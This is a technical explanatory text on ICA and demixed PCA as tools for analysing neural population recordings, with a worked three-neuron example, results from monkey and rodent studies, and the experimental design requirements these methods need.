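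ICA assumes that assemblies fire independently, so when two assemblies tend to fire together, it cannot recover both accurately. If they always fire together, it can only return them as one. ICA can also give different answers on the same data when it starts from different random weights. Hu and colleagues list convergence to local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, among ICA's known problems. Running the algorithm many times and keeping only the components that recur guards against this, but a component can recur in every run and still reflect a wrong assumption.

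### Separating cells in calcium movies

In a calcium-imaging movie, each row of the data matrix is a pixel instead of a neuron, and the sources are the cells. A cell's encoding vector is its image, and its signal is its brightness over time. Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and Schnitzer (2009), in *Automated analysis of cellular signals from large-scale calcium imaging data*, used ICA to recover both without outlining the cells by hand.

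ICA has a firmer basis for finding cells in calcium imaging data than for most of its other uses on the brain. Kwan (2010), in *Toward reconstructing spike trains from large-scale calcium imaging data*, explains that a cell covers a small patch of neighbouring pixels and usually lights up in only a few frames. Its pixel weights and its activity are therefore both sparse. The result is also easy to check, because a cell has a recognisable shape and an electrode can record its spikes directly. Mukamel and colleagues made such recordings in the cerebellum, and the extracted signals matched the spikes well.

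Their procedure first uses PCA to discard dimensions that contain mostly noise, and then applies ICA. The code they released, *CellsortICA.m*, maximises skewness, which is the average of y³ for a signal y with mean zero and variance one. Skewness suits calcium signals because they jump up after a spike but never jump down. An equal mixture of two independent, equally skewed signals has 71% of the skewness of either one, so skewness is highest when each output contains the signal of a single cell.

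Analysts can require independence between the cells' signals over time, between their images over space, or a compromise between the two. Mukamel's thesis, *Biophysical Modeling and Optical Imaging Tools for Studies of Cerebellar Motor Learning* (2008), calls the method spatio-temporal ICA, which uses both kinds of information.

The procedure extracted the activity of more than 100 Purkinje cells (the main output neurons of the cerebellar cortex) and Bergmann glia (a type of supporting cell) from single recordings in awake mice. It also revealed small zones of Purkinje cells that fired in synchrony. The zones stayed the same whether the mice rested or moved, but synchrony within them rose when the mice ran.

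ICA looks for independent signals, so it tends to put cells that are active at the same time in one component. This is the desired result in assembly detection, but it is an error when the goal is to identify individual cells. Mukamel and colleagues therefore added a step that splits a component's image into separate patches, one for each cell. This step works only if the cells are apart in the image.

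Kwan tried the software on other tissue. In mouse visual cortex it found about 90% of the active cells, although the exact set varied with the number of principal components kept. In the spinal cord it found only some of the active cells, because the neurons fired at high rates and so were not sparsely active. In simulations by Mukamel and colleagues, errors could rise suddenly when the signal was very weak or there were more than about 200 cells. Kwan suggested analysing smaller parts of the image separately.

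*Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video data* (Zhou, Resendez and colleagues, 2018) gave ICA a tougher test, using movies from a microendoscope, a thin lens for imaging deep in the brain. These movies have a bright, blurred background that fluctuates along with the cells. In a simulated movie of 200 overlapping neurons, PCA followed by ICA found 195, but made their signals almost uncorrelated even where the true signals were correlated. When two neighbouring cells had a correlation of 0.9, ICA could often separate them, but it added downward spikes that real calcium signals don't have. The paper's own method, which models the background and forbids negative signals, found all 200 cells. In a recording from mouse striatum, it extracted 692 components, compared with 547 for PCA followed by ICA.

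If ICA weakens the correlations between cells when it extracts the cells from calcium data, a later search for assemblies, or groups of cells that fire together, will be less reliable.

### Giving an assembly a meaning

Neither application needs condition labels or repeated trials. But assembly detection requires neurons recorded at the same time, so it could not use the 832 neurons of the vibration experiment, which came from many separate sessions. It also cannot use trial averages, because averaging removes most coincidences that occur at different moments in different trials.

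Interpreting an assembly requires other measurements. Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort compared assembly activity in the rat hippocampus with the electrical rhythm of the surrounding tissue. The activity typically rose and fell at theta frequency, several cycles per second, and different assemblies were linked to different phases of the rhythm. The 2026 goal-learning study tracked the number, membership and strength of assemblies in the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex as animals learned.

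Replay during sleep provides another test, in which the analyst finds patterns during one period and measures their strength in another without refitting them. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues describe how Peyrache and colleagues used principal components to extract patterns from the prefrontal cortex of learning animals. The patterns reappeared in later sleep, mostly during brief bursts of hippocampal activity called sharp-wave ripples, but not in sleep before the task. *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical–hippocampal reactivation patterns* (2026) adds ICA to this approach. It identifies assemblies in 20-millisecond bins of prefrontal activity recorded while animals run a maze, then compares their reactivation in REM and non-REM sleep.

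Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues warn against comparing an assembly's strength in the period used to find it with its strength in other periods. The weights fit that period's chance correlations as well as its real ones, so the strength there will usually be higher even if nothing changed. Comparing sleep before the task with sleep after it avoids this bias, because the weights were fitted to neither period.

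## How does demixed PCA separate task variables?

ICA separated the stimulus from the decision in the three-neuron example without labels, but it relied on the two signals being independent and non-Gaussian. Demixed PCA uses the experimenter's labels to look for components that each depend on a single task variable, and it doesn't rely on the shape of the signals' distributions.

Kobak and colleagues present demixed PCA as a compromise between a classifier and PCA. In their illustration, two neurons respond to three stimuli over time. Stimuli 1 and 2 evoke similar activity, while stimulus 3 evokes very different activity. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard classifier, finds the axis that best separates the stimuli relative to the spread of activity within each. This axis separates all three cleanly but spaces them equally, which hides the similarity between the responses to stimuli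 1 and 2. PCA preserves the distances between points as well as a single axis can, but its axis mixes the effect of the stimulus with changes over time, so the stimuli overlap. Demixed PCA separates the stimuli and roughly preserves the distances between them.

### Splitting the activity into parts

The method first splits each neuron's activity by marginalization, which means averaging over all task variables except those of interest. After subtracting the neuron's overall mean, the analyst computes five parts:

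- The condition-independent part is the average over all trials at each time point.
- The stimulus part is the average for each stimulus at each time point, minus the condition-independent part.
- The decision part is the same calculation for each decision.
- The interaction part is whatever remains of each condition's average after subtracting the first three parts.
- The noise is the difference between a single trial and its condition's average.

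In the three-neuron example, neuron 1's activity is 2g + s + d. If the time course g is +1 early in every trial and −1 late, the neuron's early activity in the four conditions is 4, 2, 2 and 0. Their average, 2, is the condition-independent part. The two conditions with s = +1 average 3, so the stimulus part for s = +1 is 3 − 2 = 1. The decision part for d = +1 is also 1. These three parts add up to 4, the neuron's actual activity when s and d are both +1, so the interaction part is 0.

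The interaction is zero throughout the example because the mixing is linear. A larger interaction would indicate more nonlinear mixing. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* applied demixed PCA to the half second before a target appeared. Position accounted for 52% of the explained variance, the task for 26%, and their interaction for 20%, so the population's response to position depended considerably on which task the animal was doing.

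For the whole population, the split is

X = X_t + X_s + X_d + X_sd + X_noise,

where the subscripts t, s, d and sd stand for the condition-independent, stimulus, decision and interaction parts. Every matrix has the same size as X, with averages repeated wherever they apply. A full analysis of variance would also separate a constant effect of the stimulus from one that changes over time. Kobak and colleagues merge the two because they expect every neural signal to change during a trial. If all conditions have equally many trials, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up. In the example, the variances are 12, 2 and 2, which sum to the total of 16.

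### The loss and its three-step solution

Demixed PCA then finds a decoder D_φ and an encoder F_φ for each part φ except the noise, by minimizing

L = Σ_φ ‖X_φ − F_φD_φX‖².

The decoder reads the full activity X, but the encoder has to rebuild only the part X_φ. Since the parts are uncorrelated, each term of the sum splits in two:

‖X_φ − F_φD_φX‖² = ‖X_φ − F_φD_φX_φ‖² + ‖F_φD_φ(X − X_φ)‖².

The first term on the right is the variance in part φ that the components miss. The second is the variance that enters the components from the other parts and from noise. A good stimulus component therefore captures the stimulus part and cancels the other parts and the noise.

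The minimization is a regression in which the matrix of coefficients, F_φD_φ, can have a rank of at most q, the number of components. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression, and it has an exact solution in three steps:

1. Predict the part from the full activity by ordinary least squares. The coefficients are A = X_φXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Run PCA on the prediction AX and keep the q leading directions as the columns of a matrix U.
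3. Set the encoder to F_φ = U and the decoder to D_φ = UᵀA.

The second step works because the least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every linear function of X, so no choice of components can reduce them. The remaining task is to approximate AX with q components, which PCA does with the smallest possible error. Unlike FastICA, the algorithm needs no random starting point and can't get stuck in a local optimum. Its first component is also the same whether the analyst extracts one component or ten.

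LDA can be written as a regression of the same form, with X_φ replaced by a table of zeros and ones marking each data point's class. Demixed PCA is therefore fitted to reconstruct the average activity for each label, including the distances between averages, rather than the labels themselves. In the four datasets that Kobak and colleagues analysed, the two methods gave very similar components. They suggest that this may be because the decisions were binary and the activity for different values of a variable was rather evenly spaced. For those recordings, the main advantage of demixed PCA over LDA was that it could reconstruct the activity.

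### Why the encoder and decoder differ

As in ICA, a decoder has to cancel the other variables, so its weights generally differ from the encoder's. In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) considered whether the method needs both an encoder and a decoder.

Demixed PCA needs encoders to reconstruct the activity and to calculate how much variance each component explains. Without decoders, an analyst could still run PCA separately on the part of the activity tied to each task variable. The results would be perfectly demixed by definition, but only because averaging over many trials had already removed the other variables. An animal has to act on a single trial, so it can't do this averaging. A decoder needs only the activity at one moment, so another neuron could in principle compute the decoder's output through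 its synapses.

A simple approximation shows how the encoders and decoders are related. The analyst takes about ten leading principal axes from each part as encoders, joins them into one matrix, and uses its pseudo-inverse (a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that aren't square) as the decoders. With too few axes the demixing is poor, and with too many the decoders overfit. The approximation also shows that demixed PCA must fail if the stimulus and decision change the population's activity along the same direction, because no set of weights can then cancel one and keep the other.

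### Demixed PCA on the three neurons

In the three-neuron example, the encoding vectors of the stimulus and decision are 60 degrees apart, so they can be separated. The stimulus part of the activity is s on neuron 1, −s on neuron 2 and zero on neuron 3. The least-squares step gives this matrix of coefficients:

| Predicted stimulus part of | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Weight on neuron 3 |
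|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Neuron 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are multiples of (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), so the prediction has only one direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2. This is the encoder. The third step gives the decoder √2 × (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Moving the factor √2 from the decoder to the encoder leaves their product unchanged and gives the decoder (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and the encoder (1, −1, 0). Applying this decoder to the neurons' activity gives

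[(2g + s + d) − 2(2g − s) + (2g − d)] / 3 = 3s/3 = s.

The contributions of g are 2, −4 and 2, which sum to zero, and the two contributions of d also cancel. Similarly, the decision's decoder is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and its encoder is (1, 0, −1).

ICA found these same components, but demixed PCA also labels each one with a task variable. Together with the component for g, they reproduce all the activity. If the analyst keeps only two components, demixed PCA explains less of the variance than PCA does. The components for g and the stimulus together explain 87.5%, compared with 93.75% for the first two principal components.

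If g is alertness that drifts from trial to trial, marginalization assigns it to the noise. The stimulus decoder stays the same if the analysis uses single trials with all three neurons recorded together, because the decoder still has to cancel g.

### Overfitting and the ridge penalty

Exact least squares can be unreliable with hundreds of neurons. The 2014 preprint explains that when there are about as many neurons as independent data points, many directions in the data have almost no variance. A decoder can use such a direction to fit one part and avoid the others, but only with very large weights that amplify the tiny signal there. On new trials, the same weights amplify noise.

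Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding μ‖F_φD_φ‖² to the loss, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The least-squares step becomes

A = X_φXᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹.

In the three-neuron example, setting μ to 8, the number of columns in X, changes the stimulus decoder to (2, −3, 1)/8. The component's signal becomes (5s + d)/8, so about 4% of the signal's variance now comes from the decision, but the component is less sensitive to noise. If each neuron had independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the original component would have 67% as much variance as the stimulus signal. With the new decoder, the ratio falls to 56%.

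Kobak and colleagues choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They hold out one random trial per neuron in each condition, fit the components to the averages of the remaining trials, and test how well the held-out trials predict those averages. They repeat this ten times for each candidate strength and choose the strength with the smallest average error. The neurons came from different sessions, so each held-out "pseudo-trial" combines trials recorded at different times.

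In the 2016 analysis, the best penalty worked barely better than no penalty. The loss in that version includes each neuron's noise variance, which enters the equation in the same place as the penalty μ and also keeps the weights small. Kobak and colleagues caution that the penalty may matter more for neurons recorded simultaneously.

### Earlier versions and regression axes

Like PCA, the first versions of demixed PCA required all axes to be perpendicular. One of them, difference of covariances, handles two variables by subtracting one part's covariance matrix from the other's and taking the eigenvectors of the result. For the stimulus and decision in the three-neuron example, it gives the stimulus axis (0.73, −1, 0.27). The signal along this axis doesn't depend on g, but the decision still accounts for about 7% of its variance because the axes have to be perpendicular.

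*Demixing Population Activity in Higher Cortical Areas* (Machens, 2010) extended the approach to more variables, and a probabilistic version from 2011 also handled interactions. Kobak and colleagues compared the 2011 version with the current one using the demixing index, which is 1 for a perfectly demixed component. In the vibration data, the average index over the first 15 components was 0.76 for PCA, 0.95 for the 2011 version and 0.98 for the current one. The 2011 version captured a very similar amount of variance to the current one, but it missed some weak components, including every decision component in one dataset.

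Another approach, targeted dimensionality reduction, regresses each neuron's firing rate on the task variables and uses the coefficients as weights, taking them from the time when they are largest across the population. It then adjusts the axes to make them perpendicular, and the result depends on the order. In the three-neuron example, if the stimulus comes first, its axis stays at (1, −1, 0) and its signal is 2s + d, so a fifth of its variance comes from the decision. The decision axis becomes (1, 1, −2), and its signal is 3d. Reversing the order gives a pure stimulus component and a mixed decision component. Kobak and colleagues had to pick the best order separately for each dataset.

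In the vibration data, the two regression-based components for stimulus and decision explained 22% of the variance, compared with 23% for averages of selected neurons and 69% for six principal components. The comparison with principal components is somewhat unfair because it sets two components against six. Stimulus and decision components also leave out condition-independent activity, which turned out to be most of the signal, so even a perfectly demixed pair could not have explained much of the variance.

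### What the method found in four datasets

The four datasets are the ones in which Kobak and colleagues looked for clusters of neurons.

| Neurons | Brain area | Task | Conditions | What the interaction part reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 832 | Monkey prefrontal cortex | Compare two vibrations | 6 frequencies × 2 decisions | Joint effects of frequency and decision |
| 956 | Monkey prefrontal cortex | Judge whether two squares appeared in the same place | 5 locations × 2 decisions | Location of the second square |
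| 437 | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | Choose a water port according to an odour | 2 odours × 2 decisions | Whether the rat was rewarded |
| 214 | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | The same, with mixtures of two odours | 4 mixtures × 2 decisions | Reward and confidence |

In all four datasets, demixed PCA captured almost as much variance as PCA, which sets the upper limit, so very little variance was lost by separating the variables. More was lost in the three-neuron example because two of its encoders overlap strongly, whereas most encoders in the recordings were close to perpendicular.

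The components reproduced the main findings previously reported for each dataset. In the vibration task, one stimulus component remained active throughout the delay, as expected if it carries the memory of the first vibration. A second stimulus component showed that the population's representation of the frequency gradually rotated during the delay.

The researchers who collected the data for the task with two squares had also recorded from the same area before training, when the monkeys saw the squares but made no decision. In those recordings, demixed PCA found components for the squares' locations but none for the decision or the memory of the first square. The method therefore doesn't find a meaningful component for every label it receives.

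In the odour-mixture task, an interaction component varied with the difficulty of the choice before the rat knew whether it would be rewarded. The component's pattern across correct and incorrect trials matched the rat's predicted uncertainty, although confidence was not one of the labels.

**Condition-independent activity** made up 65–90% of the signal variance in the four datasets. Signal variance is the variance of the trial averages minus an estimate of the noise that averaging did not remove. This noise is unevenly divided among the parts. With six stimuli and two decisions, about 42% of it falls in the stimulus part and another 42% in the interaction, so both would look larger than they are without the correction. Kobak and colleagues attribute the dominance of condition-independent activity partly to overall rises in firing during certain periods of the task. They suggest more tentatively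 that movements and changes in attention could also contribute if they occur at consistent times in each trial. Many earlier analyses did not show this activity.

**Angles between encoders.** Demixed PCA doesn't require the encoders of different variables to be orthogonal. The first 15 components of each dataset gave 277 pairs from different parts, and in 38 of these pairs (14%) the encoders were significantly non-orthogonal at p < 0.001. Chance would produce fewer than one such pair. The proportion is similar without condition-independent components, at 8 of 53. When two encoders are non-orthogonal, neurons that express one component also tend to express the other or its reverse.

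Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, argue that near-orthogonality between demixed components is a real finding, because the method does not impose it, and that it may reduce interference between signals. But near-orthogonality doesn't show that the brain actively keeps the signals apart, because two sets of random weights over many neurons are also nearly orthogonal, as the 2014 preprint points out. With 832 neurons, the test counts any angle between about 83 and 97 degrees as compatible with random weights. Most pairs therefore look as if each variable were assigned to neurons independently of the others.

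The argument also doesn't apply to components of the same variable, because the algorithm makes their encoders exactly orthogonal. Bayones and colleagues describe premotor recordings in which persistent and short-lived information about one stimulus occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. Such an angle is informative only if the analyst estimated the two subspaces separately.

### Testing components against shuffled trials

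Demixed PCA returns a stimulus component even if the neurons carry no information about the stimulus, because it can fit noise in the averages. Kobak and colleagues therefore test whether they can use each component to identify the conditions of trials not used to fit it.

Cross-validation measures how accurately demixed PCA components classify task variables. It holds out one trial per neuron in each condition, combines these into a pseudo-trial for that condition, and fits demixed PCA to the remaining trials. For a stimulus component, the remaining trials give an average value for each stimulus at each time point. The component's decoder is then applied to each pseudo-trial, which is assigned to the stimulus with the nearest average. Decision components classify decisions in the same way, and interaction components classify all the conditions. Repeating this with 100 random choices of held-out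 trials gives an accuracy for each time point.

Shuffling the data 100 times gives the accuracies expected by chance. Each shuffle randomly reassigns each neuron's trials to conditions, keeping the number of trials per condition the same, and the whole procedure is then repeated. A component counts as significant during a period if its real accuracy exceeds all 100 shuffled accuracies for at least ten consecutive time bins (100 milliseconds). In the task with two squares, the decision components reached about 75% accuracy after the second square appeared, compared with 50% by chance and close to the best result previously reported.

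Refitting the components to every shuffled dataset makes this a fair test of overfitting. But requiring ten consecutive bins is less strict than it sounds, because smoothing the firing rates made neighbouring bins similar. The pseudo-trials also lack the fluctuations that neurons share on a real trial. If these fluctuations resemble the effect of the stimulus, the decoder would be less accurate on real trials than in this test.

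### What the label on a component means

A component is labelled a stimulus component because it was fitted to reconstruct the part of the neural activity that varies with the stimulus. It could still reflect an unlabelled variable that changes along with the stimulus, and neither the demixing index nor the shuffle test can rule this out.

Kobak and colleagues analysed only correct trials in the vibration task, so the monkey's decision always matched which vibration was faster, and a "decision" component could reflect either. In the odour task, the rat's decision also determined where it moved, so the decision component may partly reflect its movement or position. The interaction parts in the table also mostly reflect variables that a reader would not guess from the name "interaction".

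When a variable has several components, they are even harder to interpret individually. Demixed PCA separates the stimulus part from the other parts, but the components within the stimulus part are perpendicular and ordered by variance, as in PCA. The later axes may therefore have no separate meaning, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the second and third stimulus components in the vibration task.

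The 2014 preprint shows how much these axes depend on the analyst's choices. It compared the standard stimulus components with a version that divided each trial into three periods and looked for components active in only one. The second version gave components that were easier to interpret, including one active only during the delay that looked like a memory signal. Yet the first four components explained nearly the same variance in both versions, 5.8% in the standard one and 5.4% in the other. The apparent memory component's clear timing came from the periods the analyst had chosen.

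Applying a decoder to new material without refitting it further tests its label. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) did this with texts instead of neurons. It used a language model to convert passages from narratives about Cinderella and about a routine into lists of numbers, then used demixed PCA to separate the progression over time that both kinds of narrative shared from the differences between them. It then applied the leading time decoder to a separate collection of short stories. The control was the decoder for the differences between the narratives, which should not track time in the new stories.

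## What must an experiment supply before demixed PCA can be used?

Demixed PCA starts from averages for each stimulus, each decision and each combination of the two. Most of its requirements ensure that these averages can be computed and compared. When an experiment can't meet these requirements, regression methods can use assumptions in place of some of the averages.

### Named variables with discrete values

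The analyst can average the trials for each stimulus only if the experimenter has decided which trials had the same stimulus. The analyst must therefore specify the variables in advance, and each variable must take a few discrete values that recur across trials.

Henke, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction*, applied demixed PCA to duration, a continuous quantity. They trained gerbils to watch a black screen and then walk along a virtual corridor for as long as the screen had lasted. The experiment used only seven durations, from 3 to 7.5 seconds, so each one recurred. Demixed PCA treats the durations as category labels, and swapping the labels of the shortest and longest would leave the components unchanged. The method therefore can't use the order of the durations or predict the response to an eighth.

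Grouping the values can also change what a label means. In the monkey task with two squares, the first square appeared in one of eight places. Kobak and colleagues followed the original studies and grouped each neuron's trials by the square's distance from the place that neuron responded to most, which left five values. No real trial shows the square at every neuron's preferred place, so the stimulus components describe composite population activity that no single trial would produce.

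### Every combination of values

The interaction part measures how each condition differs from what the stimulus and decision averages predict, so it is undefined for a condition that never occurred. Missing conditions also distort the other parts. For example, if a stimulus always led to the same decision, the average for that stimulus includes the full effect of the decision.

This problem arose in the odour-mixture task. The rats made essentially no mistakes on the two pure odours, so there were no trials with, for example, a pure left odour and a right choice. Kobak and colleagues therefore fitted demixed PCA to the four mixtures only, though they still plotted the pure-odour activity alongside the results.

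When neurons come from separate sessions, each neuron must also have trials in every condition. The analysis kept only neurons with at least five trials per condition in the monkey tasks and at least two in the rat tasks, which had fewer neurons.

The requirement also limits which variables an analyst can label together. In the odour tasks, odour side and choice determine the reward, so only four of the eight combinations of these three variables can occur. Reward therefore can't be a third variable and appears instead as an interaction between odour side and choice.

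The second square in the monkey task appears as an interaction for a similar reason. It was in the same place as the first on match trials and in the opposite place on non-match trials. With only two places, the design would be:

| First square | Trial type | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Match | Left |
| Left | Non-match | Right |
| Right | Match | Right |
| Right | Non-match | Left |

A neuron that responds only when the second square is on the left is active in the first and last rows, so its average response is the same for both positions of the first square and for both trial types. Its stimulus and decision parts are therefore zero, and all its differences between conditions fall into the interaction. If the analyst instead labelled trials by the positions of the two squares, this neuron would have a pure stimulus response, and the match decision would become the interaction.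 A large interaction part is therefore evidence of nonlinear mixing only with respect to the chosen labels.

### Unequal numbers of trials

Animals make their own decisions, so conditions rarely have equal numbers of trials. Suppose the decision d usually follows the stimulus s in the three-neuron example. Once the shared signal g has averaged out, neuron 2 carries −s and nothing about the decision.

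| | d = +1 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = +1 | 100 trials, neuron 2 at −1 | 10 trials, neuron 2 at −1 |
| s = −1 | 10 trials, neuron 2 at +1 | 100 trials, neuron 2 at +1 |

Neuron 2 averages (−100 + 10)/110 = −0.82 over all trials with d = +1, and +0.82 over those with d = −1, so it seems to carry the decision almost as strongly as the stimulus. In a simulation with the same trial counts, Kobak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between two neurons that were uncorrelated when the counts were equal. With unequal trial counts, the parts of the activity are correlated, so their variances don't sum to the total variance and the loss no longer splits into a missed part and an intruding part.

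Their remedy, re-balancing, first averages the trials within each condition and then gives every condition equal weight. For d = +1, neuron 2's average becomes (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, as it should. The result is noisier, because an average of 10 trials now counts as much as an average of 100. In this example, the noise variance of the decision average is about three times what it would be with 55 trials in each condition. Re-balancing doesn't work if a condition has no trials, and it gives a lot of weight to rare error trials, which may differ from other trials in other ways, such as how alert the animal was.

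Scarce trials also make it hard to measure how noise is shared between neurons, which the decoder needs an estimate of when the neurons are recorded together. In the simulations of *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, Heller and David (2022) needed about 100 repetitions of a stimulus to estimate the shared noise of two neurons well. They needed about 50 to estimate the strongest pattern of shared noise across 100 neurons when the noise had a realistic spread over dimensions, which is still more than many behavioural experiments have.

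### Trials on a common clock

Averaging at each time point assumes that the same moment in two trials corresponds to the same stage of the task. This was not true in the odour tasks, because the rats set their own pace. Kobak and colleagues marked five events in each trial: entering the odour port, leaving it, entering the water port, receiving the reward and leaving the water port. They then stretched or compressed the activity between successive events so that each event fell at its median time. As a check, they also tried joining together short windows cut from around the events, and got similar components.

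Stretching suits activity that tracks the animal's progress through an interval, but it distorts activity that tracks elapsed time. The choice would matter a lot in the gerbil experiment. A neuron that always peaks two seconds into an interval peaks 67% of the way through a 3-second interval but 27% of the way through a 7.5-second one, so after stretching it appears to depend on duration. A neuron that always peaks halfway through appears to depend on duration if the trials are not stretched. Henke and colleagues found activity that scaled with duration while the gerbils reproduced an interval, but little evidence of such scaling while the gerbils measured one, so no single alignment would suit the whole trial.

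### Enough neurons, few variables

In their four datasets, Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing. This number is a rule of thumb, but in any dataset a decoder needs enough weights, one per neuron, to cancel every signal except its own. In the three-neuron example, the stimulus decoder has to cancel g and d while keeping s, which takes three weights. With only neurons 1 and 2, the least-squares solution gives the signal (17s + 8d − 2g)/21, and 18% of its variance comes from the decision. In real recordings, each part has several dimensions. Ten encoders for each of four parts make 40 directions, which can't be linearly independent with fewer than 40 neurons.

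The number of parts doubles with every added variable. Two task variables give four parts, including the condition-independent one, three give eight, and four give 16. The number of conditions also grows. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (2020), Aoi, Mante and Pillow reanalysed data from a task in which monkeys saw dots that varied in both motion and colour, and a cue told them which to judge. Six motion strengths, six colour strengths, two contexts and two choices make 144 conditions. Five trials in each would require 720 trials per neuron, and only the weakest stimuli produced enough errors for reliable statistics. With this many variables, Kobak and colleagues think ordinary regression on single neurons is likely to be more useful than demixed PCA.

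### Signals that differ in direction

Recording more neurons doesn't help separate two variables that affect the population in the same way. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), the original analysis of the dot task, reported this problem in one of its two monkeys. The neurons' weights for colour and choice were so strongly correlated in that monkey that the two signals could not be separated, although they could be in the other monkey.

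Signals that are nearly parallel can be separated in principle, but the decoder amplifies noise. If each neuron in the three-neuron example has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the encoding vectors of s and d keep their lengths but meet at an angle θ while staying perpendicular to that of g, the noise in a perfectly demixed stimulus component has a variance of

1 / (2 sin²θ).

The signal's variance is 1. At the original 60 degrees, the noise variance is 0.67. At 10 degrees it is about 17.

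### Where unlabelled activity goes

An experiment can meet all these requirements and still mislead, because a variable without a label can't have a component of its own. Its activity still has to go somewhere, and where it goes depends on how the variable is related to the labels:

- If it follows the same course in every trial, it enters the condition-independent part.
- If it differs between stimuli, decisions or their combinations, it enters the corresponding part.
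- If it varies unpredictably from trial to trial, it counts as noise.

A movement that correlates with the decision can be mistaken for part of it. Suppose that a movement u has a variance of 1 and averages 0.6 when the decision d is +1 and −0.6 when d is −1. The decision part then includes 0.6d from the movement, which accounts for 36% of the movement's variance. The other 64% is noise, most of which disappears in the trial averages, but the 0.6d remains and can't be distinguished from the decision. If the movement's encoding vector is m, the decision encoder changes from (1, 0, −1) to (1, 0, −1) + 0.6m, so it can give weight to neurons that carry only the movement.

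In the gerbil experiment, Henke and colleagues recorded 1,766 units, and running speed significantly affected 27% of them, although usually only weakly. They used demixed PCA to separate the effect of duration from the time course common to all durations, but did not label running speed. Speed changes common to every interval would therefore enter the time course, and those that differed between short and long intervals would enter the duration components. They kept the affected neurons because they wanted to study the whole population. The gerbils had to walk only when reproducing an interval, and Henke and colleagues acknowledged that running and other unobserved behaviour might explain some differences between measuring and reproducing it.

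Recording the movement doesn't solve the problem, because demixed PCA applies each label to a whole trial, whereas speed changes from moment to moment. Labelling entire trials as slow or fast would double the number of conditions, and every duration would need trials of both kinds. Uninstructed movements dominated the neural activity that Musall and colleagues recorded in mice, so even in a well-controlled experiment much of the activity may lack a suitable label. In natural behaviour, posture, speed and gaze all change continuously and together, and all the combinations that demixed PCA needs rarely occur.

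Labels can also be missing for things the experimenter controls. In *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, Imani, Radkani and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from mice that compared the contrast of two patterns, one on each side, and turned a wheel to respond. Their demixed PCA had labels for the contrast on one side and for whether the mouse turned the wheel, but not for the contrast on the other side, although the correct response depended on both contrasts. If that contrast differed between trials with and without a turn, the "decision" part would include a visual response. The labels also affected later steps, because they used the components to sort neurons into groups and then excluded the stimulus and interaction groups. For their tests of single neurons, they avoided the problem by comparing trials in which both contrasts were the same.

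### A design with three tasks

*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) used the task as a variable. Two macaques performed three tasks in each session. In two attention tasks, a cue told the monkey which of four landmarks to watch, and the monkey released a bar when that landmark brightened. The cue appeared either at the landmark or near the centre of the screen. In the third task, the monkey remembered a position and later looked towards it. All 12 combinations of task and position occurred. Probes in the frontal eye fields of both hemispheres recorded 48 channels at a time over 12 sessions. The median number of trials per task ranged from 244 to 589, depending on the monkey and the task.

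Just before the cue, 90% of the variance depended on the task. The first task component separated the memory task from the two attention tasks, and the second separated the attention tasks from each other. In the study's interpretation, the first component mainly reflects a difference between working memory and attention.

But the memory task, unlike the others, required an eye movement instead of a hand movement and had no landmarks on the screen. It also always came last, because the monkeys refused to do the attention tasks after it. The study found no difference between the first and second tasks of a session, but this can't rule out an effect of always coming third. The study also argues that the frontal eye field stops representing stable landmarks after a short time, and it leaves open whether the first component reflects the type of response.

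Timing is another possible explanation. The cue appeared 500 milliseconds after the monkey began to fixate in the memory task, and 700 to 1,900 milliseconds after in the attention tasks. As a baseline, the analysis subtracted each trial's activity between 500 and 200 milliseconds before the cue. In the memory task, this period began at the start of fixation, so a brief response to fixating could produce a difference between tasks just before the cue, even if the neurons carried no information about the task.

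The interaction between task and position later in the trial is ambiguous too. Only the memory task required the monkey to plan an eye movement to the cued position. Suppose a neuron encodes this plan, with activity of +1 or −1 depending on the position, and has activity of 0 in the attention tasks. A third of its variance then falls into the position part and two thirds into the interaction, so a motor plan present in only one task could produce an interaction. To separate the effect of the task from that of the motor plan, an experiment would have to vary the two independently, for instance by having monkeys respond with both the eyes and the hand in every task.

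### Regression in place of averages

Targeted dimensionality reduction takes its weights from regression coefficients, so it doesn't need a separate average for every condition. Instead, it assumes that each neuron's activity changes in proportion to each variable:

x(t) = α(t) + β₁(t)z₁ + β₂(t)z₂ + … + noise,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the values of the task variables. For the dot task, four coefficients and a constant at each time point replace 144 averages. The variables can be graded, and some combinations can be missing. Mante and colleagues used it to find axes for choice, motion, colour and context, and limited the analysis to the first 12 principal components to reduce noise. The results were reliable in the sense that population activity estimated from half of the trials explained 94% of the variance in the other half.

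The original method gives each variable only one axis. Its model-based successor, by Aoi and colleagues, allows several. It describes the activity of all neurons in one condition as

Y = z₁W₁S₁ + z₂W₂S₂ + … + noise,

where each W holds a variable's encoding vectors and each S holds the matching time courses. A statistical criterion that weighs fit against complexity chooses the number of vectors. The encoding vectors of different variables don't have to be perpendicular, and a variable that always equals 1 captures condition-independent activity. Unlike demixed PCA, the model can predict the response to a condition that never occurred.

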